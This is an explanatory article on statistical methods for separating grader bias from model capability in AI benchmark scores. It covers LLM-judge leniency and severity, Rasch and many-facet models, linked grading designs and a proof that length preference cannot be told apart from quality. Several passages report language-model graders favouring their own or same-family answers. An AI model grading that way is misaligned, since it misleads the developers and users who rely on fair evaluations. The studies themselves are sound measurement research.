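# Separating Grader Bias from Model Capability in Benchmark Scores

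## What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and forecasters plot them over time to see how fast the field is progressing. Answers to multiple-choice questions can be checked against a key. But many benchmarks now ask for essays, proofs, programs or medical advice, and a grader has to judge whether each answer is good enough. The grader is often another language model, because human experts are slow and expensive.

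A benchmark score is normally the average of the marks a grader gives to the tested system's answers over all the items. The tested system is the AI model, or the model plus its tools, that produces the answers. An item is a single question or task. The grader is whatever marks the answers: a person, a language model, a test script that runs a program, or an answer key. A high score can come from a good system or a generous grader, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

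In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Benchmarks rarely come with an equally good account of how capability, the unobserved property of a system that their designers want to measure, produces the number on the leaderboard. Grader bias, a systematic difference between the scores a grader gives and the scores the answers deserve, is one of the things besides capability that can affect that number.

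### How graders distort scores

Some graders are lenient toward every model they grade. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most of the graders approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that approved everything would have been right more than 90% of the time.

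Other graders are harsh to everyone, a tendency that educational testers call severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave 12 language models 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points on the same essays. Yet all 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well, between .47 and .56. Subtracting 189 from every mark does not change a correlation, so the statistic people commonly use to choose graders cannot detect the largest effect in the study.

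Favouritism is harder to identify because a grader may prefer its own answers out of bias or because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this in a medical evaluation by holding the answer fixed and changing the grader. Every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders ranked that same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking how often a grader prefers an equally poor answer from a comparable system before attributing its preference for its own wrong answer to bias.

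A grader's measured favouritism depends heavily on the comparison used. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of models grade one another in 9,312 pairwise verdicts. Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 percentage points more support from their own grader than from the other graders. The more obvious measure, how much more a grader supports its own family than the others, made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi look fair (about zero). But that measure almost perfectly tracked the quality of the families' answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

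A grader can also compress the scale, marking weak answers too high and strong ones too low. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models bunched their scores in the middle. Sunkavalli's essay graders seemed to do this too, scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of that gap comes from error in the human scores. The "weakest" fifth includes decent essays that a human happened to mark down, and a second grader will tend to score them higher. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on four sets of English essays that two people had scored independently, using one person's marks to sort the essays and the other's to judge the models. Compression persisted on two sets, was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth.

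Grader effects can be small. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), where graders worked from a detailed scoring guide, the grader's identity accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. When the experimenters removed both the guide and the official answer, scores rose and reliability fell sharply. The size of the grader effect seems to depend largely on how many decisions the scoring rules leave to the grader.

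### The score equation

With right-or-wrong verdicts, a little algebra shows how grader error enters the score. Let π be the system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are in fact correct. Let q1 be the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and q0 its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. An answer can earn a "correct" verdict by two routes:

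- It is correct and the grader recognises it. This happens for a share q1 × π of all answers.
- It is incorrect and the grader misses the error. This happens for a share (1 − q0) × (1 − π).

The expected score p is the sum of the two:

p = q1π + (1 − q0)(1 − π) = (q1 + q0 − 1)π + (1 − q0)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula, which goes back to work on medical screening tests. The bracket q1 + q0 − 1 is Youden's J, so the equation shortens to

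**p = Jπ + (1 − q0)**

The grader multiplies true accuracy by a factor J and then adds a constant, the rate at which it passes wrong answers. A perfect grader has J = 1 and adds nothing. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero the grader is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that subtracting one system's score from another's cancels the constant but not J, so a grader with J = 0.6 turns a real gap of ten points into an expected gap of six.

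The equation also shows why a grader's mistakes do not average out, even when they are equally likely on correct and incorrect answers. If a grader gets 10% of verdicts wrong on both kinds of answer, a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86% on average, and one with a true accuracy of 5% scores 14%.

Now take a reported score of 80% and solve for π under four different graders.

| Grader | q1 | q0 | J | True accuracy behind a score of 80% |
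|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Errs both ways | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Only rejects correct answers | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 94% |
| Only accepts incorrect answers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 67% |

The second row uses the error rates from Lee and colleagues' illustration of their method. At those rates, the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel when the system's true accuracy is exactly 75%. The score is too high for systems below that accuracy and too low for systems above it.

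More items do not help to choose among the rows. The 95% margin around a score of 80% is about 2.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 items and about a quarter of a point with 100,000. The larger sample gives a very precise estimate of p, but true accuracies of 67%, 80%, 83% and 94% remain as plausible as before because each would produce an expected score of 80%. To rule any of them out, an evaluator needs information about q1 and q0, for instance from a calibration set, which is a batch of answers with both the grader's verdicts and trusted labels from careful human checking.

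The equation uses one q1 and one q0 for the grader, but a grader that favours some systems has different values for different systems. Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 80%. If the grader has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 on the first, that system scores 78%. If it is slightly more lenient with the second, at q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.6, that system scores 84%, a six-point lead that comes entirely from the grader. Jain and colleagues' own correction method treats a grader's error rates as the same for every system, which they call a strong assumption.

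### From true accuracy to capability

True accuracy depends on both the system and the set of items, so it falls when the items are harder, even if the system has not changed. Capability, θ, is meant to stay the same across item sets. Analysts relate the two using a curve from educational testing.

The curve works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 80%, or odds of four to one, has log-odds of 1.39. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds that a system answers an item correctly equal the system's capability minus the item's difficulty. A system whose capability matches the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above, but a fourth unit adds only three percentage points. Plotted against capability, the chance of success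 forms an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. At the flat ends, a small error in a score produces a large error in the capability estimate. The curve for multiple-choice items also needs a floor because, as Truong and Koyejo note, a system that guesses at random among four options will still get about 25%.

The S-curve is steeper for some benchmarks than for others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one capability number per system. In its *Methodology* for the index, the research organisation Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a system's index number rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A gain of 20 percentage points can therefore reflect a large or a modest gain in capability, depending on the benchmark.

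The four readings of the 80% score are also further apart on the log-odds scale than their percentages suggest. True accuracies of 67%, 80%, 83% and 94% correspond to odds of 2, 4, 5 and 16 to one, or log-odds of 0.69, 1.39, 1.61 and 2.77. If all the items are equally difficult, these differences in log-odds are differences in capability. On this scale, the gap between 83% and 94% is more than five times the gap between 80% and 83%.

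### What data can and cannot settle

Statisticians compare explanations by their likelihood, the probability that a given set of parameter values would produce the observed data. If a grader approves 800 answers out of 1,000, all four rows of the table have the same likelihood, since all four predict 80%. A Bayesian analyst can still get an answer by adding a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are probable before seeing the data. Someone who is initially confident that q1 is near 0.9 and q0 near 0.7 will arrive at an estimate near 83%. But when two explanations have equal likelihood, the ratio of their probabilities remains exactly what the analyst assumed at the start, even after a million items.

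A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it at a single value. The expected score p is identifiable from one grader's verdicts, but true accuracy, q1 and q0 are not identifiable from those verdicts alone. A calibration set is a different kind of data, and adding one can make these three quantities identifiable.

A milder defect of capability on the log-odds scale is that its zero point is arbitrary. Adding five units to every system's capability and every item's difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore every prediction, unchanged, so the zero point cannot be determined from data. In curves with adjustable steepness, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Capability is then identifiable only up to a choice of origin and unit, just as the same temperature is 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet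 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* calls the resulting scale arbitrary. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar curve to ratings given by language models and anchors the scale with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on answer quality. Such conventions are harmless as long as nobody reads meaning into them. Severity also has an arbitrary zero point. When Sunkavalli measured it from the average grader instead of from the human scores, the zero point moved but the 219-point spread stayed the same.

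Other quantities could be determined with enough data, but would need far more than anyone has. If a grader has q1 = 0.55 and q0 = 0.5, both known exactly, then J is 0.05 and the grader is barely better than a coin flip. A system that is always wrong scores 50% and one that is always right scores 55%, so with unlimited items the score would determine true accuracy. With 1,000 items, though, the margin of error on the score is about three points either way, which covers most of that range. Estimating true accuracy to within five points would take roughly 150,000 items. The problem is worse when the evaluator must also estimate the grader's error rates, because Lee and colleagues show that the number of human labels needed climbs steeply as a grader approaches chance.

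### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can show that a certain kind of data will never separate capability from grader bias, or that it will under stated conditions, but it cannot be used to measure how biased real graders are. To measure that, researchers compare verdicts with trusted labels. This gives q1 and q0 directly, but only for the answers they checked, and the results are only as reliable as the labels. Researchers can also show a grader the same answer twice with something irrelevant changed, such as its position or the name attached to it. Any consistent change in the verdict is then due to the grader, but the experiment does not show which verdict was right.

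Existing judging data are cheaper and far more plentiful, but statistical fits to them depend more on assumptions. Choi and colleagues compute a reliability figure from a grader's ratings alone and take a low value as a sign that the model is unfit to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) disputes this interpretation. The figure compares how much the answers vary in quality with the error in estimating their quality, so the same grader will get a lower figure if the answers are similar in quality. According to the paper, answering any question about the grader itself requires trusted labels or varied wordings of the grader's instructions.

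Audits examine the items, the answer keys and the scoring rules. They can catch a wrong answer key that may never be apparent from the scores alone, since every system that answers the item correctly loses the same point.

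## Statistical models that include both systems and graders

The Rasch model has no term for the grader, so analysts who use it treat every recorded verdict as correct. This is reasonable when a program can mark the answers. Truong and Koyejo, for example, focus on responses that are either right or wrong, often judged by exact match with a key. The assumption is unreasonable when graders differ in severity, a problem examination boards have long faced. They can seldom have every examiner mark every script, so a candidate who draws a harsh examiner loses marks through bad luck. Educational testers responded by adding a term for each grader to the model.

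### Adding the grader to the Rasch model

With b for an item's difficulty, the Rasch model sets the log-odds of a correct answer at θ − b. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, his dissertation at the University of Chicago, extended the model to graders. Testers call anything that systematically affects the marks a facet, hence the name many-facet Rasch model. For pass-or-fail verdicts it reads

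**log-odds of a pass = θ − b − s**

where s is the grader's severity. One unit of severity has the same effect as one unit of difficulty. If a system's capability is one unit above an item's difficulty, a grader of severity 0 passes its answer 73% of the time and a grader of severity 1 passes it 50% of the time.

Many graders award marks on a scale, and the model then needs thresholds. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, compare the probability of each mark, P(k), with the probability of the mark just below it:

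**log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − b − s − t(k)**

The threshold t(k) is the extra difficulty of getting from mark k − 1 to mark k. Suppose an answer can earn 0, 1, 2 or 3 marks, the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, the item's difficulty is 0 and the system's capability is 1. With a grader of severity 0, the log-odds of the three steps are 2, 1 and 0. The four marks then have probabilities of about 2%, 15%, 41% and 41%, and the average mark is 2.2. With a grader of severity 1, every step is one unit harder, the probabilities become 13%, 37%, 37% and 13%, and the average drops to 1.5. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies an equation of this form to people and language models that rated summaries.

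The equation above has one set of thresholds for all graders, so it does not fit a grader who compresses the scale well. Linacre and colleagues therefore also give a version in which each grader has personal thresholds. They tried both versions on the marks that 15 judges gave to 287 candidates for certification as histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. With shared thresholds, judge C was stricter than judge G by 0.23 units. With personal thresholds, G was stricter than C by 0.25 units. The standard errors were around 0.1 for each judge, so neither gap is large, but the order of the two judges depended on which version the analysts chose.

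The terms are additive whichever thresholds an analyst chooses. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for Linacre's fitting program Facets, describes each rater as an independent expert with a specific amount of severity. In the basic model, each grader is equally strict with every system.

### How fitting divides the credit

Fitting the model means finding the system capabilities, item difficulties and grader severities that make the observed marks most probable. In a Rasch model, these are the values at which the predicted total for each system, item and grader equals the observed total. A grader's total may be low because the grader is strict or because the answers were weak. Comparing the grader's marks with those other graders gave the same systems distinguishes the two explanations.

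Graders who give similar average marks can differ in strictness if they mark candidates of different ability. Thomas Eckes found this in marks from a German writing test, which he analysed in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Raters 12 and 15 gave almost the same average mark, 3.61 and 3.58, but in the fitted model rater 15 was 2.2 units stricter because that rater's essays came from stronger candidates. Eckes estimated that if both had marked the same candidate of average ability, rater 12 would have given 3.94 and rater 15 only 3.32.

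In a small example, three systems answer a large set of items, all of difficulty 0, and two graders each mark every answer.

| System | Pass rate from grader 1 | Log-odds | Pass rate from grader 2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2.5 | 82% | 1.5 |
| B | 82% | 1.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| C | 62% | 0.5 | 38% | −0.5 |

Grader 2's log-odds are one unit below grader 1's for every system, so grader 2 is one unit more severe. Under either grader, A is one unit above B, and B is one unit above C. If the average severity is set to 0, grader 1 has severity −0.5, grader 2 has severity 0.5, and the capabilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. These relationships are harder to see in percentages, because the same difference in severity lowers A's score by 10 percentage points, B's by 20 and C's by 24.

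The model reproduces the six pass rates with only four numbers: an overall level, two differences between systems and one difference between graders. Because there are two more pass rates than fitted numbers, the fit also tests the model. If grader 2 had been one unit harsher than grader 1 on A and B but three units harsher on C, no choice of capabilities and severities would have reproduced the table.

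Real examinations produce far fewer marks. In the histotechnology examination, each candidate submitted work on 15 items, and three judges marked five items each. The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51. The model estimated an ability of 0.43 units for a candidate with a raw score of 25 out of 45, and 0.41 for another with a raw score of 33. Linacre and colleagues attribute the eight-point difference entirely to the judges each candidate was given. But only one judge marked each piece of work, so the adjustment relies on each candidate being about equally good at all 15 items, after allowing for their difficulty. If the first candidate was unusually bad at the items a harsh judge marked, the model overestimates that candidate's ability.

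### Linked and unlinked designs

Now suppose that grader 1 marks only A and B, and grader 2 marks only C. Three of the six pass rates remain, with log-odds of 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B and −0.5 for C. Here are two sets of values that reproduce them exactly.

| | Graders equally severe | Grader 2 much more severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of grader 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Severity of grader 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Capability of A | 2.5 | 0.5 |
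| Capability of B | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Capability of C | −0.5 | 1.5 |

C is the weakest system in the first solution and the strongest in the second. The two solutions have the same likelihood, so collecting more marks of the same kind would not help to choose between them. C ranks above B if grader 2 is more than two units stricter than grader 1, and above A if grader 2 is more than three units stricter. A leads B by one unit in either solution because the same grader marked A and B.

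One shared system is enough to resolve the ambiguity. If grader 2 also marks B and passes 62% of its answers (log-odds of 0.5), then grader 2 is one unit stricter than grader 1, and the capabilities are again 2, 1 and 0. But fitting the model uses every pass rate, which leaves none to check it. If grader 2 is unusually harsh to B in particular, the model will overestimate grader 2's overall strictness and therefore C's capability.

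Capabilities and severities are comparable across a whole study only if its systems and graders form a single network, in which each grader is linked to every system it marks. The links can be indirect. In the German writing test, rater 6 re-marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without rater 6, those 17 would have split into separate groups of seven, eight and two, and severity could not have been compared between groups. Items need links too. Linacre and colleagues describe a plan in which one judge marks every answer to the first item and another judge marks every answer to the second. Under that plan, a lower average on the second item could mean either that the item was harder or that its judge was stricter.

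According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, another part of the Facets manual, the program's output for unlinked data is one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. The manual also describes a subtler failure, in which graders mark the same systems but the marks are too extreme to be informative. If two graders both pass everything that system A produces, their marks show that A's answers were easy to pass but not which grader is more severe, or by how much. Graders should pass some of a linking system's answers and fail others.

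Graders can be linked without every grader marking everything. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) starts from 1,152 marks, with 12 judges each marking three essays from each of 32 students. It then shows a linked plan with 180 marks and another with only 96. In the 96-mark plan, each essay is marked once, and each student's three essays go to three different judges. Because this plan uses a twelfth of the original marks, its standard errors would be roughly three and a half times as large. When most work will get only one mark, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all raters mark one common set of examinees.

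Designs can also lose their links by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes raters who are supposed to rotate but keep working with the same partners. A benchmark could lose its links similarly if its maintainers switched to a new language model for grading and used it only on new systems. The old and new scores would then be as hard to compare as B and C above. If the maintainers had kept the old systems' answers, they could restore the link by having the new grader mark some of them.

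Without new marks, an analyst has to add an assumption. For unlinked tasks, the Facets manual suggests assuming either that the tasks are equally difficult or that the groups of people who did them are equally able on average, and it recommends trying both. For the three systems, assuming equally severe graders gives the first solution in the table, with C last. Assuming that C is as capable as the average of A and B makes grader 2 stricter by 2.5 units and puts C between A and B. Equal average ability is a fair assumption when an examination board has assigned candidates at random, but it is much harder to defend for AI systems that different developers built at different times.

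### Leniency that all graders share

Even when every grader marks every system, analysts have to choose where zero lies on the model's scale. Adding one unit to every capability and every severity leaves θ − s unchanged, so the predicted pass rates stay the same. Analysts usually set an average to zero. Eckes did this for both rater severity and the difficulty of the marking criteria. In the example above, setting average severity to zero gave capabilities of 2, 1 and 0.

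But graders can be lenient on average. Suppose that careful human checking would show grader 1 to have a severity of −1.5 and grader 2 a severity of −0.5, each one unit more lenient than its fitted value. These graders would produce exactly the six pass rates in the first table if the systems had capabilities of 1, 0 and −1. The systems' true accuracies would then be 73%, 50% and 27%, whereas the fitted capabilities imply 88%, 73% and 50%. Nothing in the table distinguishes the two cases. Adding a hundred graders would not help if they were all lenient by the same amount, because the convention would still set their average severity to zero.

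The arbitrary origin is a more serious problem in the many-facet model than in the ordinary Rasch model, where it does not affect any system's chance of answering correctly. In the many-facet model, shifting one unit between capability and severity changes the estimate of how many answers were actually correct. The differences between systems do not change, so A is still one unit ahead of B. But a claim that A answers 88% of the items correctly, or that it has passed a standard set in advance, assumes without verification that the graders are fair on average.

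More elaborate models use the same convention. *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* (Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki, 2025) models courses in which students grade one another. Each grade is the student's true score plus the grader's error, minus the difficulty of the assignment. Graders differ in consistency as well as bias, and a student's ability can be correlated with how he or she grades. To make the parameters identifiable, the model sets both the average ability and the average grader bias to zero. An "unbiased" grader is therefore one who is as generous as the average classmate. If the whole class grades generously, the assignment will appear easier than it is.

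To recover the absolute level, an analyst needs at least one grader whose severity is known independently of the marks. A trusted expert panel can serve as that grader if it marks some of the same answers as the others. The analyst then sets the panel's severity to zero and measures the other graders' severity relative to it.

### When a grader favours one system

A grader's severity applies equally to all systems, so modelling favouritism requires an additional term, called an interaction. It measures how far a grader's marks for a particular system differ from what the grader's severity and the system's capability would predict. Eckes adds an interaction to the many-facet model by subtracting a further parameter for each pair of rater and examinee.

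Suppose grader 1 passes 97% of A's answers instead of 92%, which raises the log-odds from 2.5 to 3.5, and the rest of the first table stays the same. A is now two units ahead of B according to grader 1 and one unit ahead according to grader 2. The marks are enough to calculate this difference of differences, which is one unit, but not to identify its cause. Grader 1 may be favouring A by one unit, or A may be two units ahead of B and grader 2 may be biased against it. Both graders may also be biased, with the one unit split between them in any proportion. An analyst can choose between these explanations only with a reference grader, one who is known or assumed to treat the systems alike. If grader 2 is a panel of trusted experts, for example, the analyst can conclude that grader 1 is favouring A. Analysts face a similar difficulty when they add bias terms to models of paired comparisons,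 in which a grader picks the better of two answers.

Estimating interactions also requires many marks for each pair of grader and system. In the German writing test, most pairs had only three marks. Rater 5 gave examinee 295 a total of 12 when the model predicted 9.1, a bias of 3.57 units with a standard error of 1.16. Of the 611 pairs of rater and examinee, 3.9% had estimates at least twice their standard error, about what chance would produce. The marks were more informative about the 54 pairs of rater and marking criterion, where 18.5% of the estimates were that large, so the raters were apparently inconsistent in how strictly they applied the different criteria. Benchmarks usually have more items per pair. For the one-unit interaction above, if the verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 units either way with 50 items per pair and 0.45 units with 1,000.

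A grader-by-system interaction can arise even when the grader does not favour any particular system. The earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, scores strong systems too low and weak ones too high. A system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 87%, which is about one unit lower in log-odds, and one with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, which is 0.4 units higher. Fixed error rates therefore do not produce the constant shift in log-odds that the many-facet model uses to represent a grader's bias.

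If all the graders favour the same group of systems, the marks contain no interaction. Eckes met this problem when he looked for gender bias. Women scored 0.66 units higher than men, and the individual raters showed no significant differences in how they treated the two groups. Either the women wrote better or the raters as a group favoured them. Eckes concluded that the difference was probably real, based on earlier research that included an analysis of 165 studies showing a slight female advantage in verbal tasks. Someone who finds that a panel of language models gives higher marks to answers written by language models would need similar outside evidence to tell whether those answers are better.

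### The Skewed Score framework

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have applied similar ideas to language models that grade, which they call autograders. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the quality of the systems and the behaviour of the graders in a single regression. It explains the method through an imaginary researcher, Florence, who marks answers from 1 to 10 and wants to know whether an autograder can replace her.

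The regression predicts a position on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten marks. The position is the sum of an intercept, a term for the grader and a term for the system. In one example, two systems each answer 50 questions, and Florence and the autograder both mark all 100 answers. The fitted model shows that the autograder is harsher than Florence and that the first system is better than the second. This is a linked design, so the two effects can be separated, as explained above. The method is Bayesian, and its priors partly replace the zero-average conventions. For example, a tight prior puts the lowest cutpoint near −4, which keeps the intercept and the cutpoints from shifting together.

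Florence can also use the model to find out why graders disagree. In another example, several graders mark repeated answers to four questions, and Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is below zero. When she removes each grader's estimated severity, alpha is much higher. Most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness, which an analyst can correct, rather than from erratic marking.

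To look for self-bias, Dubois and colleagues add a coefficient for each combination of grader and system. Florence now has two autograders, each built on the same model as one of the two systems. With three graders and two systems, the model has six of these coefficients in addition to the intercept, the grader terms and the system term, which is more than the six combinations can determine. The system term can change without affecting any prediction if the combination coefficients change to compensate, so the split between them depends on the priors, which pull every coefficient towards zero.

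Dubois and colleagues compare an autograder's coefficient for its own system with its coefficient for the other system, and find a difference that suggests self-bias, although the intervals partly overlap. But some of that difference could be a real advantage in quality that the system term does not capture. A safer quantity is the lead an autograder gives its own system over the other, minus the lead Florence gives it. The marks determine this quantity whatever the priors, and it measures self-bias if Florence is a fair reference.

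To account for length bias, a version of the model for paired comparisons includes the difference in length between the two answers, multiplied by a coefficient that can vary between graders. A positive coefficient means that the grader tends to choose the longer answer, after allowing for which two systems wrote the pair. Dubois and colleagues interpret this as a preference for length regardless of quality, but the regression can't fully support that interpretation because it has no term for the quality of individual answers. If a system's longer answers are also more complete, a fair grader will have a positive coefficient too. Comparing the autograder's coefficient with Florence's helps, provided that length itself doesn't sway her choices.

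The hierarchical version is for studies with several human graders and several autograders. Each grader's severity comes from a distribution for its type, human or machine, and the model estimates the average and spread of each distribution. The model pulls the estimate for a grader with few marks towards the average for its type, which makes the estimate more stable. The difference between the two averages shows whether autograders as a group are harsher or more lenient than people. Here Dubois and colleagues treat the human scores as a form of ground truth. This reveals leniency shared by all the autograders, but the model still can't separate leniency that people and autograders have in common from the zero point of its scale.

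All the scores in *Skewed Score* are simulated, and Dubois and colleagues chose how biased the simulated graders were. The examples can therefore show that the regressions detect biases of a given size and form, and other researchers can use them to test the code. They are not evidence that real autograders are harsher than people or prefer their own answers, or that real biases add up in the way the regression assumes. For the hierarchical example, Dubois and colleagues simulated the data without an explicit division into two types of grader, and the hierarchical model predicted the scores about as well as the simpler one. They used the hierarchical model anyway to show how to read its output, but when the two models predict about equally well, they advise researchers to prefer the simpler one unless they have a theoretical reason for the more complex one or find it easier to interpret.

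## Proof that some grader preferences cannot be separated from quality

Many evaluators ask a grader to pick the better of two answers instead of marking each one. The grader's severity then doesn't matter, since even a harsh grader has to choose a winner. But the grader can still choose for a bad reason, such as an answer's length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that we cannot tell from these verdicts how much of an answer's success comes from such a preference and how much from its quality.

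### The Bradley-Terry model and its bias terms

Evaluators usually turn paired verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each competitor has a quality θ, and

**log-odds that a beats b = θa − θb**

This is the Rasch model with the opponent's quality in place of the item's difficulty. The zero point is again arbitrary. A one-unit advantage again means winning 73% of the time, and a two-unit advantage means 88%. The competitors can be individual answers or whole systems. If they are whole systems, θ is capability.

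To allow for a biased grader, Xu and colleagues add two terms:

**log-odds that a, in first place, beats b = θa − θb + c(xa − xb) + κ**

Here x is some attribute of an answer, such as its length, and c is how much the grader rewards that attribute. In the main experiments, x is 1 for an answer padded with authoritative-sounding clauses and 0 for a terse one. The last term, κ, is the grader's preference for whichever answer comes first.

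A standard way to correct for a suspected influence on scores is to add a term for it to a regression, and this has worked well for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline system. The baseline system won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The researchers then fitted a regression with terms for the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and set the length term to zero to predict the verdicts on answers of equal length. This changed the win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

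*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) includes terms for position, length and the grader's own model family in a single statistical model. The paper rightly argues that more comparisons cannot remove a consistent bias. It also argues that a better statistical model can do so at almost no cost. But a length term measures bias only if the data can distinguish a taste for length from a preference for better answers that happen to be long. The same limit applies to the length coefficient in *Skewed Score*.

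### The proof

Suppose every answer has its own quality and one fixed value of x. Pick any number δ, add δx to the quality of each answer and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

(θa + δxa) − (θb + δxb) + (c − δ)(xa − xb) + κ

The new qualities add δ(xa − xb) to the original log-odds, and the new coefficient subtracts the same amount, so the predicted verdict is unchanged for every pair of answers and every value of δ.

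For example, suppose answers A and B are elaborate (x = 1) and answer C is terse (x = 0). We ignore position for now. The grader prefers A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Three explanations reproduce these figures exactly.

| | No taste for elaboration (c = 0) | Moderate taste (c = 1.5) | Strong taste (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of A | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
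| Quality of B | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Quality of C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, A, B |

C is the worst answer in the first column and the best in the last. A stays one unit ahead of B in every column because both are elaborate and the grader's preference for elaboration helps them equally.

The comparisons determine each answer's apparent quality, θ + cx, up to an arbitrary zero point. In the example, it is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, whichever column is true. Xu and colleagues work with pools of 30 answers, for which the model has 32 parameters: 30 qualities, c and κ. The comparisons can determine only 30 independent quantities. The two they leave undetermined are the zero point, which is harmless, and the split between quality and bias.

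Measuring length differently does not help, because the logarithm of the word count is still one fixed number per answer. Fang and colleagues state the general rule that if an attribute stays constant across comparisons, the model can absorb it into the competitors' strengths.

The AlpacaEval regression avoids this problem by making a stronger assumption. It gives each system one capability term for all 805 instructions, rather than a separate quality for each answer. Because the length of a system's answers varies, an analyst can measure whether the system wins more often when it writes more. Attributing that pattern to grader bias requires assuming that the system's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, after allowing for the difficulty of the instruction. If each answer has its own quality, the proof applies again.

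Even under that assumption, the regression needs some long and some short answers from every system. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this. One of the models trained for that paper wrote answers about 1,900 characters longer than before, so its length-controlled win rate may be wrong.

### Why the position effect escapes

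An answer has the same length in every comparison, but it can come first in one and second in another. Suppose A's apparent lead over B is one unit and the grader's preference for the first answer, κ, is also one unit. With A first, the log-odds that the grader picks the first answer are 1 + 1 = 2. With B first, they are −1 + 1 = 0. Adding the two results cancels the lead and leaves 2κ, so κ is 1. Subtracting the second from the first cancels κ and leaves twice the lead. No change in the answers' qualities could produce the same results as the position preference, because the preference helps A in one comparison and hurts A in the other.

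Many evaluators average the verdicts from the two orders and leave κ out of the model. In this example, A wins 88% of the time from first place and 50% from second, an average of 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8 units when the real gap is 1. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that averaging shrinks small gaps by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the grader's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. If the grader picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and small gaps shrink to about 36% of their true size. Averaging treats the two answers evenly, but it makes a grader with a strong position bias look insensitive to quality.

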